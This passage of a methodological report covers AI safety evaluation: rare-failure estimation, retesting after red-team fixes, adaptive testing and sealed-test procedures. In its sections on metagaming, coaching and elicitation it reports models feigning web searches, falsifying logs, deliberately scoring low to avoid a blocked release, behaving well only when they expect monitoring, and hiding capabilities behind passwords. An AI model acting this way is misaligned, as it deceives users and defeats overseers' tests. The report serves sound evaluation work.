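where both averages are over the investigator's prompts. The second average is a penalty for writing prompts that users rarely write. In the category example, if the investigator writes queries in the category in the same proportions as users do, each is 50,000 times as likely to come from the investigator as from a user. If each also fails 30 per cent of the time, the bound is again 6 per million. Transluce has proposed what it calls a propensity bound. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes this as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses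 meet a criterion written in ordinary language. A low value of such a bound is no evidence of safety, because the investigator may simply have missed the common failures.

A tester who has records of real conversations can estimate the rate of bad replies without searching for them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast, then compared it with the rate after release, using the same automated graders.

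They also tested how well prompts selected for earlier failures predict ordinary use. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, which is little better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real product.

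Replaying conversations can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI calculates that a failure must occur in about 0.003 per cent of conversations, or one in 33,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000.

Importance sampling can estimate lower rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and reweight the results. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 samples and the altered version gives it once in ten. Each such reply then counts as one thousandth of a reply. If 1,000 samples from the altered version include about 100 harmful replies, together they count as about a tenth of a reply, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with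 a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

Angell and colleagues also showed that one reply per query is a poor guide to rare failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful queries when it answered each query once, choosing the most likely word at each step. With 10,000 random samples per query, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent of the queries. Harmless-looking rewrites could change a query's failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be very wrong for another.

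The altered version has to cover all the likely ways of failing. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, each once in a million replies, and the altered version makes only one of them common. A few thousand samples will usually contain only that one, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the other appears, its weight is so large that the estimate becomes far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and train the altered version to avoid it. On two small models, they estimated events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95 per cent of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search over inputs often find no trigger for the rarest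 outputs and so estimate a probability of zero.

A tester can also forecast rare failures from the pattern of more common ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one reply shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score of −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

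This method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. If a tester enters prompts from an optimised search, the forecast applies to further prompts from that search, and the rate for ordinary users could be very different.

### Retesting after a fix

Suppose a red team has found one working attack for each of 40 goals. The developer trains the model to resist these attacks and reruns them, and the new version blocks 38. But new attackers with the same budget reach 12 of the 40 goals. The table adds three hypothetical comparisons that the developer needs to judge the fix.

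| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks that work | 40 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Original goals that fresh attackers reach | 30 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Held-out goals that fresh attackers reach | 28 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | 6 of 200 | 30 of 200 |

Testing with the known attacks exaggerates the improvement for two reasons. The developer trained against those attacks, so the figure after the fix is too low, and the list included only attacks that had worked, so the figure before it is too high. Sending fresh attackers against both versions gives a fairer comparison. Fresh attackers reached 60 per cent fewer goals after the fix, compared with a 95 per cent drop for the known attacks.

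Replaying known attacks is still an easy way to check that a particular weakness hasn't returned, but it provides little evidence of general safety. If a superficially fixed model would block every attack on the list 95 per cent of the time and a robust one 99 per cent, then by Kaur's formula, a replay in which the model blocks every attack provides 0.06 bits of evidence that it is robust.

Attackers who test the new model should not have taken part in the original search, and they need to see its replies so that they can adapt to its refusals. Some should start from the old attacks, because real attackers may know these and try small changes. The tests of both versions should use the same budget, judge and stopping rule.

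Held-out goals, which the developer should not see until the fix is final, show whether the fix works beyond the cases the developer worked on. In the example, the number of held-out goals reached falls by 8 out of 40, or 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 41 points. The fix may therefore not have made new goals any harder to reach, and the tester would need to try more of them to tell. Kaur also recommends reporting success rates for held-out families of attack, since a model may learn to resist one technique, such as role play, and remain vulnerable to another.

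The harmless requests check for over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would pass every attack test but be useless. The most informative ones resemble the attacks in wording or subject, such as a question about how to recognise a phishing email. In the example, refusals of harmless requests rise from 3 to 15 per cent, so some of the apparent gain in safety comes from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

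CAISI's hijacking tests, described earlier, show how far known attacks can understate what new attackers achieve, but they didn't involve a fix.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) compares OpenAI's o3 before any safety training with the released version, although without fresh attackers. In a scenario where the model is under pressure to falsify a log of readings above a safety limit, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of runs. In another, where the model learns that a high test score will block its release, misaligned actions such as deliberately scoring low rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. A developer who tested only the log scenario would have missed the increase.

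Even the success on the log scenario is hard to interpret, because the share of runs in which the model reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored fell at the same time, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down. It also warns that when developers turn failures caught in real use into new evaluations and then improve their models against them, they could favour models that misbehave only when they expect no monitoring.

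### When the test coaches the model to behave safely

A tester can make a model behave more safely within a single conversation. Suppose a tester playing a user asks an agent to delete an audit log, and the agent agrees. The tester then asks whether this is allowed, and the agent apologises and refuses. A judge who grades only the end of the conversation will record safe behaviour, but a user who wanted the log deleted would not have asked that question. Transluce avoids this problem in its rubric for overstated success by judging each session at its worst point, so a later apology or correction doesn't cancel a misleading claim.

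Signs of a test can have the same effect even if the tester doesn't object to anything. In one of OpenAI's examples, a version of o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but reasoned that someone monitoring the conversation would see it and concluded that it should comply. OpenAI also reports that o3's remarks about being in an alignment test causally affected how often it misbehaved.

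Models recognise some tests far more easily than others. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. In its reasoning, it cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model was thinking about being tested at the time. However, GPT-5.2 reasoned about being in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of alignment-evaluation runs, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

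Changing one condition in the prompt can also affect how much a model reasons about an evaluation. In OpenAI's scenario about blocked releases, this reasoning increased during training when a high score would block release, but not when a low score would. Both versions told the model it was in an evaluation, so the difference came from the stated consequence. These comparisons show that test recognition depends on context, but they don't track how it changes from one turn to the next.

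Scoring only the first response prevents the tester's later messages from coaching the model, because the model hasn't seen them yet. It doesn't remove signs of a test from the opening message, and it misses failures that take time to develop. *FIGS* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in conversations with five user turns. Only 6 per cent of the failures its judge cited were in the first reply, and about 60 per cent were in the last two. For cold or lecturing replies to personal disclosures, 34 to 38 per cent of the failures were in the first reply.

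A tester can apply the same principle later in a conversation by fixing everything up to a chosen point and scoring only the next reply, as Williams and colleagues did. Their fixed openings contained replies from an older model, but those replies caused less error than the differences in software. To measure coaching, the tester can continue the same conversation with an ordinary user's message in some runs and with the objection in others. If the agent takes the harmful action in 30 of 100 runs after the ordinary message and 5 of 100 after the objection, the objection lowered the rate by 25 percentage points, and the estimated rate for users who wouldn't object is 30 per cent.

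## Choosing test questions in response to earlier answers

An evaluation can choose questions based on a model's earlier answers without giving the model any feedback. The standard form of this method in licensing exams for nurses and doctors is computerized adaptive testing, in which software gives strong candidates harder questions and weak candidates easier ones, because a question someone is almost certain to get right provides little information. As long as the marks stay within the software, choosing questions this way doesn't coach the model, but it can still distort the score in other ways.

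### A short adaptive test worked by hand

Adaptive tests use item response theory, which places the ability of the test taker and the difficulty of each question, or item, on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

Here t is the model's ability (no longer the attempt number), b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73 per cent when a = 1 and 88 per cent when a = 2. The tester estimates a and b beforehand from the answers of many other models or people, a step called calibration.

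Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the cycle that follows. The software starts with a guess at the ability, asks the item that is most informative at that value, marks the answer, updates the estimate, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule. The information in an item is

a²P(1 − P)

which is largest when P is 50 per cent.

Suppose a bank has four items: A (a = 2, b = 0), B (a = 2, b = 1), C (a = 1, b = 0.5) and D (a = 1.5, b = −0.5). The tester knows nothing about the model, so the starting estimate is 0 with a standard error of 1.

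| Estimate so far | Information in the unused items | Item asked | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 1.00, B 0.42, C 0.24, D 0.49 | A | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.52 | B 0.80, C 0.25, D 0.33 | B | Wrong | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 0.31 | C 0.25, D 0.40 | D | Right | 0.42 | 0.58 |

At the second step, C's difficulty almost exactly matches the estimate, but B provides three times as much information because it has twice the discrimination.

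Each new estimate is the most probable ability given the answers and the starting assumption that ability follows a normal distribution. It is the value of t that equals the sum of a(u − P) over the items asked, where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After the first answer, P for item A at t = 0.52 is 0.74, and 2 × (1 − 0.74) is 0.52, which matches t. The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), where the 1 comes from the starting assumption.

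Many tests stop when the standard error falls to about 0.3. Reaching that takes ten perfectly matched items if each item's discrimination (a) is 2, or about 40 if it is 1.

### Why percent correct loses its meaning

An adaptive test tries to select items that the model has an even chance of solving. If the item bank has enough of them, a model with an ability of −1 and a model with an ability of 2 will each get about 20 out of 40 right. The stronger model will have received harder items, but the percentage correct doesn't reflect that.

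An adaptive test can take longer when its question bank has too few hard questions for the model being tested. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 38 models on 2,815 questions from a Chinese medical exam, calibrated on more than 40,000 medical students. OpenAI's o1 got 90.7 per cent right on the full bank and 90.4 per cent on its adaptive test. Its estimated ability was above 2, but the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44 and most were close to 0, so the software could not find questions that o1 had an even chance of failing. As a result, the software needed 73 questions for o1, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

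### Why adaptive choice need not bias the estimate

Choosing harder questions for a model that is doing well need not distort its result. The probability of the whole test record is the product, over every question, of the chance that the software picks it given the earlier answers and the chance that the model answers it as it did. Only the second chance depends on the model's ability. When the software looks for the ability that makes the record most probable, the chances of picking each question are constants and don't affect the estimate. The estimate is therefore the same as if the tester had fixed those questions in advance. A stopping rule that depends only on the answers doesn't change the estimate either.

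The argument holds only if the values of a and b are correct and the answers depend only on the item and the model's ability. Even then, estimates from short tests have the usual small biases. In the worked example, the starting assumption pulls them towards 0.

In simulations, Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012, *Computerized Adaptive Testing*) found that adaptive tests gave nearly unbiased ability estimates, even with imperfect values for the items' discrimination (a) and difficulty (b). Tests of the same length with randomly chosen items gave more biased estimates, because the items often didn't match the test taker's ability.

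### How many questions adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, separated the effect of choosing questions adaptively from the effect of scoring by ability. They calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested successive versions of six other models, saved during training. The table shows each method's error in predicting a model's rank on a second benchmark for the same skill, and how much the method's scores fluctuated from one version to the next. Lower is better for both.

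| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percent correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability estimate | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability estimate | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank prediction comes from scoring by ability. Adaptive choice improves rank prediction mainly when the test is very short, but it makes scores steadier at every length. It also avoids mislabelled questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. On the knowledge test MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

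Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calibrated their items on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, their adaptive test used an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. The advantage was smaller in predicting the percentage correct on all 5,600 items, where the adaptive test was off by an average of 2.0 points and the 100 random items by 2.4.

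Li and colleagues also report that 23 to 31 per cent of models moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Both rankings used the full bank, so the scoring rule caused the changes, not adaptive choice of questions. Ten places is a small move in a list of about 3,000.

The number of questions that adaptive selection saves varies widely between safety tests. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ranked ten held-out models using subsets of items and compared the results with the models' rankings on the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively selected items out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With 38 items, the two methods performed almost equally well. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection reached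 only 0.82 with 3,000. Even where six items rank the models well, they provide almost no direct evidence of how often any one model gives an unsafe answer.

Many tasks, such as summarising a report, are scored on a continuous scale. For these, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, kept the same curve for the expected score μ but replaced the right-or-wrong outcome with a normal distribution of variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. Using about 2 per cent of the items, their method put roughly 88 per cent of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 81 per cent for the same amount of testing with random items. The method can also report a tie, which it did for half of the pairs, and it ordered about 99 per cent of the rest correctly. These savings exclude the work of calibration, and outweigh it only after about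 70 models have been tested.

Zheng and colleagues report the most striking result, which is also the hardest to accept. Their adaptive tests used 37 items on average, gave ability estimates that correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank, and ranked all 38 models in the same order. But models next to each other in the full-bank ranking differ in ability by only 0.08 on average, and the typical error of the adaptive estimates was 0.15. Errors of that size would reverse two such models about a third of the time, so a perfect match across all 38 is very unlikely. The comparison should be repeated before anyone relies on the ranking.

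### Items chosen for their errors

The software treats the calibrated values of a and b as exact, although they are estimates. If an item's discrimination is overestimated by chance, the item looks more informative than it is, and the software is more likely to choose it. This is an example of the winner's curse, and van der Linden and Glas treat it as a general problem of picking a best subset in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*.

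In an example from Veldkamp and Verschoor, 100 items have identical true properties and differ only in their calibration errors. Picking the ten that look best overstates the information in the test by 20 per cent. In simulations by Olea and colleagues, the overstatement was 12 to 24 per cent over much of the ability range after calibration on 1,000 people. With 500 people, it was about 30 per cent, and close to 40 per cent in places. Errors in estimated difficulty mattered less, because calibration estimated difficulty well.

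The main problem is that the test reports more precision than it has. If a test stops at a standard error of 0.3 but has overstated its information by 30 per cent, the real standard error is about 0.34. Banks for language models may be worse affected, because some were calibrated on few models. Hofmann and colleagues had 102, and Balkır and colleagues had 17. Li and colleagues had far more, but the average error on their HellaSwag test was about twice the 0.08 that its target standard error of 0.1 would normally imply. Overstated information could explain the gap, although they also used different estimation methods for the short test and the full bank.

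Choosing items partly at random helps reduce the overstatement. Li and colleagues pick at random from the five most informative items. Olea and colleagues tested a method that starts with nearly random items and gives information more weight as the test goes on. It reduced the overstatement without making ability estimates less accurate. Choosing by difficulty alone almost removed the overstatement but increased the error in ability estimates. Another option is to calibrate the item bank on two separate groups, then use one set of values to choose items and the other to score them.

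These remedies mostly make the standard error more accurate, but they don't improve the ability estimate. In Veldkamp and Verschoor's comparison of 20-item tests, the uncorrected method had an average error of 0.80, and the five corrected methods had average errors of 0.82 to 0.88.

Calibration can also make an item look worse than it is. When testers add new items to a bank, they often calibrate them by comparing the answers with ability estimates from the existing items. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) explains that treating those ability estimates as exact pulls the new items' estimated discrimination towards zero. An adaptive test would then tend to skip good new questions.

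### Banks fitted on older models

A question bank's difficulty ratings become less useful as new models surpass the ones used to calibrate it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model soon reaches these questions, and its answers show that it is better than the old models but give little basis for estimating by how much.

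Li and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as a calibration ages, using ARC, a set of school science questions. They calibrated the questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. When they held out one family of models, Mixtral, the error rose only to 0.091. The later models were still fairly close in time to the calibration group, so questions calibrated in 2024 could produce considerably larger errors for a model from late 2026.

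Balkır and colleagues calibrated on three companies' models and then ranked one model from each of three other families. On the two scores for TruthfulQA, a fixed set of the most informative items gave average rank correlations of −0.27 and −0.33, while adaptive selection gave 0.57 and 0.87. Three models form only three pairs, and a correlation of −0.33 means that two of those pairs were in the wrong order. This suggests that adapting to each new model gives some protection, but the sample is tiny.

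If the test questions are public, a new model may have seen a difficult one during training, and a right answer then raises its estimated ability as much as if it had worked the answer out. Adaptive tests also make it easy to predict which questions will be used most often. Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same question, and Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the questions most likely to appear. Zheng and colleagues used a secret question bank instead.

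Some newer systems learn from records of past tests which questions to ask. *Selective Mixup for Debiasing Question Selection in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that such systems tended to give easy questions to strong students and hard ones to weak students. They then overestimated the strong students' ability and underestimated that of the weak students. Badly chosen questions alone should mainly make an estimate less precise, so the systematic error suggests that the model linking answers to ability was also wrong.

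### Earlier questions that teach later ones

If a tester asks all the items in one conversation, the model's answers may depend on earlier items as well as its ability. One question can contain the answer to another, and a displayed mark can show the model which of its methods work. Suppose a model starts with an ability of 0 and gains 0.1 from each question. Its average ability over 20 questions is 0.95, and the test's estimate will be close to that. The standard error won't reveal the problem, because its formula assumes that ability is constant.

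An adaptive test given in a single conversation can reveal to a model how it is doing, even if its marks are hidden. A harder question usually follows a right answer and an easier one follows a wrong answer, so a model that noticed the pattern could infer its results.

Testers can prevent carry-over between items by starting a fresh context for each one and sending the marks only to the selection software. Zheng and colleagues presented their items independently in this way. To check an existing test for carry-over, a tester can randomize the order so that the same items come first in some runs and last in others, then compare the success rates.

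### Questions kept because one model failed them

Developers who want a difficult benchmark sometimes test a strong model on a large pool of questions and keep the ones it gets wrong. Unlike an adaptive test, which chooses each question before seeing the model's answer to it, this filter chooses afterward, so any estimate of the model's ability has to account for how the questions were chosen.

Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 questions, and 550 of these are the same. A developer keeps only the 300 that A failed. B solves 150 of them and scores 50 per cent, while A scores zero, although they scored the same on the full pool. Filtering against B would reverse the result. Rerunning A would raise its score if some of its failures were bad luck, but the questions it consistently gets wrong would still put it at a disadvantage. Models that share A's weaknesses, such as later versions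 of it, would probably be at a disadvantage too.

Adjusting for difficulty doesn't solve this, because the questions are hard for A in particular. The developer can instead filter against models that won't appear in the comparison, or keep a random share of the questions that A solved. If the developer keeps 70 of those 700 and counts each one ten times, A's score returns to 70 per cent. On average, B would solve 55 of the 70, which count as 550. Adding its 150 from the other group would bring its score to 70 per cent as well.

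### Weights for unequal selection

The same idea works when software draws questions one at a time and changes the odds as it goes. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced a weighted average that corrects for the unequal odds. Let N be the number of questions in the pool and M the number asked. For the mth question asked, let ℓₘ be 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let qₘ be the chance the software gave that question of being drawn at that step. The estimated error rate is

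(1/M) × the sum of vₘℓₘ

where

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

A question that was more likely to be drawn gets a smaller weight. If every remaining question is always equally likely to be drawn, all the weights are 1 and the result is the plain average.

Suppose the pool has three questions, X, Y and Z, and the model fails only X, for a true error rate of 33.3 per cent. The tester can ask only two questions and suspects that X is hard, so the software makes X twice as likely to be drawn as each of the others. X then has a 1/2 chance of being drawn first, with a weight of 5/6. If another question is drawn first, X has a 2/3 chance of being drawn second, with a weight of 3/4.

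| Draw | Chance | Plain error rate | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X comes first | 1/2 | 50% | 41.7% |
| X comes second | 1/3 | 50% | 37.5% |
| X is not drawn | 1/6 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all draws | | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The plain average overstates the error rate because the software looked for a failure. The weighted average is right over many repetitions, but any single run can be far off. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that uniform random sampling is also unbiased, so selective drawing is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate less variable. According to *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), selective drawing achieves this in the ideal case, where the chance of drawing each question is proportional to the model's error on it. But a tester has to guess those errors, and a failure on a question that was very unlikely to be drawn gets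 a very large weight. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) therefore judges methods by the squared difference between their estimates and the result for the full pool, which counts both bias and variability.

The weights work only if every remaining question has some chance of being drawn. An ordinary adaptive test always picks the most informative question, so it can't use the weights. The tester can instead add an anchor set, a fixed random sample of questions that every model answers in addition to its adaptive test. If the adaptive test predicts that a new model will solve 60 of 100 anchor questions but the model solves 75, the gap is about three standard errors, and the question bank probably needs recalibrating.

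## Running and reporting an evaluation that keeps practice and test apart

Most of the safeguards described so far keep help from affecting a model's score. They can be a mistake in a test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network. If the model gets too little help, its score can be too low and lead a developer to release a dangerous model, whereas a score that is too high may cause an unnecessary delay.

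The token budget alone can change an evaluation's conclusion. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the length of the longest computer security tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. For the leading models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

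Feedback can also make a large difference to scores. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI resubmit their answers up to 999 times. In one condition, the models saw whether each answer was right. In the other, they saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with the correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not have gained by eliminating options. On the mathematics, medicine and command-line benchmarks, the feedback made no statistically significant difference.

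For both gains, a run counts as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A user without the answer key would therefore gain less than 9.3 points from the runs without feedback.

### Bringing out what a model can do

In July 2025, UK AISI described its structured protocol for elicitation experiments, a checklist that standardises how its researchers bring out a model's abilities. Their techniques include prompting the model to plan, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. According to UK AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

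Researchers following the checklist set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and prevent test data from leaking into the tuning. They report failures as well as successes, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the same work. The checklist also includes practical advice, such as fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. UK AISI doesn't compare results with and without the checklist, so the protocol shows what experienced testers consider necessary but not how much it improves their estimates.

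Even a thorough tester usually can't tell how much ability they have missed. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) addressed this by training models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers had the password, so they knew what capability was hidden. They compared ordinary password-locked models with models locked by a new method, based on a technique called circuit-breaking, that makes the capability harder to elicit.

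On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it answers, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training, recovered the capability hidden by the new method. A team that had checked its prompts only on multiple-choice questions could therefore have missed the programming ability. Combining techniques also seemed to help.

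The paper recommends fine-tuning where possible. Researchers had trained its models to hide their abilities, so the experiment is a stress test and doesn't show how much ability testers miss in ordinary models. METR suggests that evaluators could test their own procedure on a password-locked model, and recommends checking that the procedure gives a reasonable score for a familiar model. Outside testers may lack the necessary access. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), UK AISI asks developers for fine-tuning access and for a version of the model without its usual refusals.

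### Tuning freely before a sealed test

If the test set is sealed, testers can use fine-tuning, oracle feedback and as many harnesses as the budget allows on the development set without inflating the final score. Only improvements that carry over to new tasks will raise that score.

A sealed test protects against overestimating a model better than it protects against underestimating it. The score shows what the model achieved with one harness, and another team might later find a better harness. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and, ideally, to have another team try to improve it afterwards. Too much tuning can also lower performance on new tasks. If the development score is much higher than the sealed score, METR suggests testing a version that is less closely fitted to the development tasks.

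### The procedure in order

1. Write down the claim and the estimand. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026), in *PREP-Eval*, propose registering the goals and plan of an evaluation in advance and documenting any later departures. The plan should name the scoring rule, control arms and analysis. UK AISI registers its rules for elicitation but leaves out the final prompts and settings, which the tuning has yet to determine.

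2. Split the tasks by family, keeping together those that share a program, source text or solution. Suppose 400 tasks come in families of five. If the tester assigns 150 tasks to development at random, about 85 per cent of the other 250 will have at least one close relative in the development set.

3. Tune on the development set, recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. METR advises continuing until the team has dealt with every major type of failure, or has fixed the top five and finds new ones emerging. Judges need tuning too, and the tester should compare their verdicts with human grades at this stage.

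4. Freeze the model, harness, judge and budgets. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording the model version, provider, code version and all settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

5. Record the first attempts on the sealed tasks, each in a new conversation on a clean machine, and save the answers before any feedback reaches the model.

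6. Run the feedback and control arms under the same budgets and stopping rule. The software has to grade answers in order to give feedback, but it should hide the totals from the testers.

7. Score the sealed set once, opening the results of all the arms together. If someone changes the harness after seeing them, the set has become a development set, and the next version needs new tasks.

8. Log every look at a score, starting with the first day of tuning. The log should show who looked, at which tasks and harness, and what they changed next. The International Network recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. If an agent does the tuning, every score it receives counts as a look, although one-bit feedback limits how much it learns each time.

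METR also asks evaluators to read every test run that scored below full marks and explain why it failed. Reading only those runs would catch mistakes that lowered the score but miss those that raised it, such as a judge accepting a wrong answer, so the tester should also read a random sample of the successes.

### One evaluation worked through

In an invented example, a developer wants to know how well its model finds hidden flags on practice machines. The developer has 400 tasks in 80 families of five. It assigns 30 families, or 150 tasks, to development and seals the other 50 families, or 250 tasks.

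The International Network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation, with two to five more tasks for early exploration. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. At 95 per cent confidence, a score near 54 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way with 80 sealed tasks, and about 6 points with 250.

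The team tries 12 harnesses. On the development tasks, the simplest scores 46 per cent and the best 62 per cent. On the sealed tasks, the best harness solves 135 of 250 on the first attempt, or 54 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 48 to 60. The team also runs the simplest harness on the sealed tasks, as it had planned, and that harness scores 44 per cent. Tuning therefore appears to add 16 points on the development tasks but adds about 10 on new ones.

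A drop from 62 to 54 per cent is not a sign of misconduct. If all 12 harnesses had a true success rate of 54 per cent and luck affected each one independently, the best score on 150 tasks would average about 61 per cent. The development tasks may also have been slightly easier, and some of the team's repairs may have worked only on them.

The interval from 48 to 60 assumes the 250 tasks are independent. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to about 46 to 62. The tester should state in the plan, in advance, which calculation they will use.

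In the feedback arm, the model receives the practice machine's error report after each wrong answer. In the sham arm, it receives a report of the same length from an unrelated task. All the arms start from the same first attempts, allow three more, and end a task at the first success.

| Attempts allowed | Fresh attempts, no feedback | Sham feedback | Real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
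| 2 | 60.0% | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 64.0% | 68.8% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% |

The final score with real feedback is 18 points above the first-attempt score. Extra attempts account for 10 of those points, the interactive format for 2, and the content of the error reports for 6. The 2 points for the format include any benefit the model gets from learning that its last answer was wrong.

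If 27 tasks succeeded only with real feedback and 12 only with sham feedback, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 6-point difference between the two conditions is about 1 to 11 points. If 20 tasks succeeded only with sham feedback and 15 only with fresh attempts, the interval for that 2-point difference is about −3 to 7 points. This interval includes zero, so the interactive format may have had no effect.

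Each number supports a different sentence.

| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| 62% | The chosen harness solved 62% of the tasks that the team used to tune and select it. |
| 54% (48 to 60) | With this harness and budget, the model solves about 54% of tasks like these on an unaided first attempt. |
| 64% | A user with four independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a success gets 64% of the tasks solved. |
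| 72% | A user who can return up to three of these error reports gets 72% of the tasks solved. |
| 6 points (1 to 11) | The content of the reports helps, beyond extra attempts and the news that an answer was wrong. |

None of these results supports the claim that the model can solve at most 72 per cent of such tasks, because a larger token budget, more attempts or a better harness could raise the figure.

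### When the procedure needs changing

A small task set may not be worth splitting. If a tester has 30 tasks and seals 20 for the test, a score near 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 points on either side. Sealing all 30 reduces the margin only to about 18, but the tester can still tune on similar tasks from elsewhere. An example protocol from METR (2024) suggests developing on public tasks, plus extra ones the team writes, and testing on private tasks.

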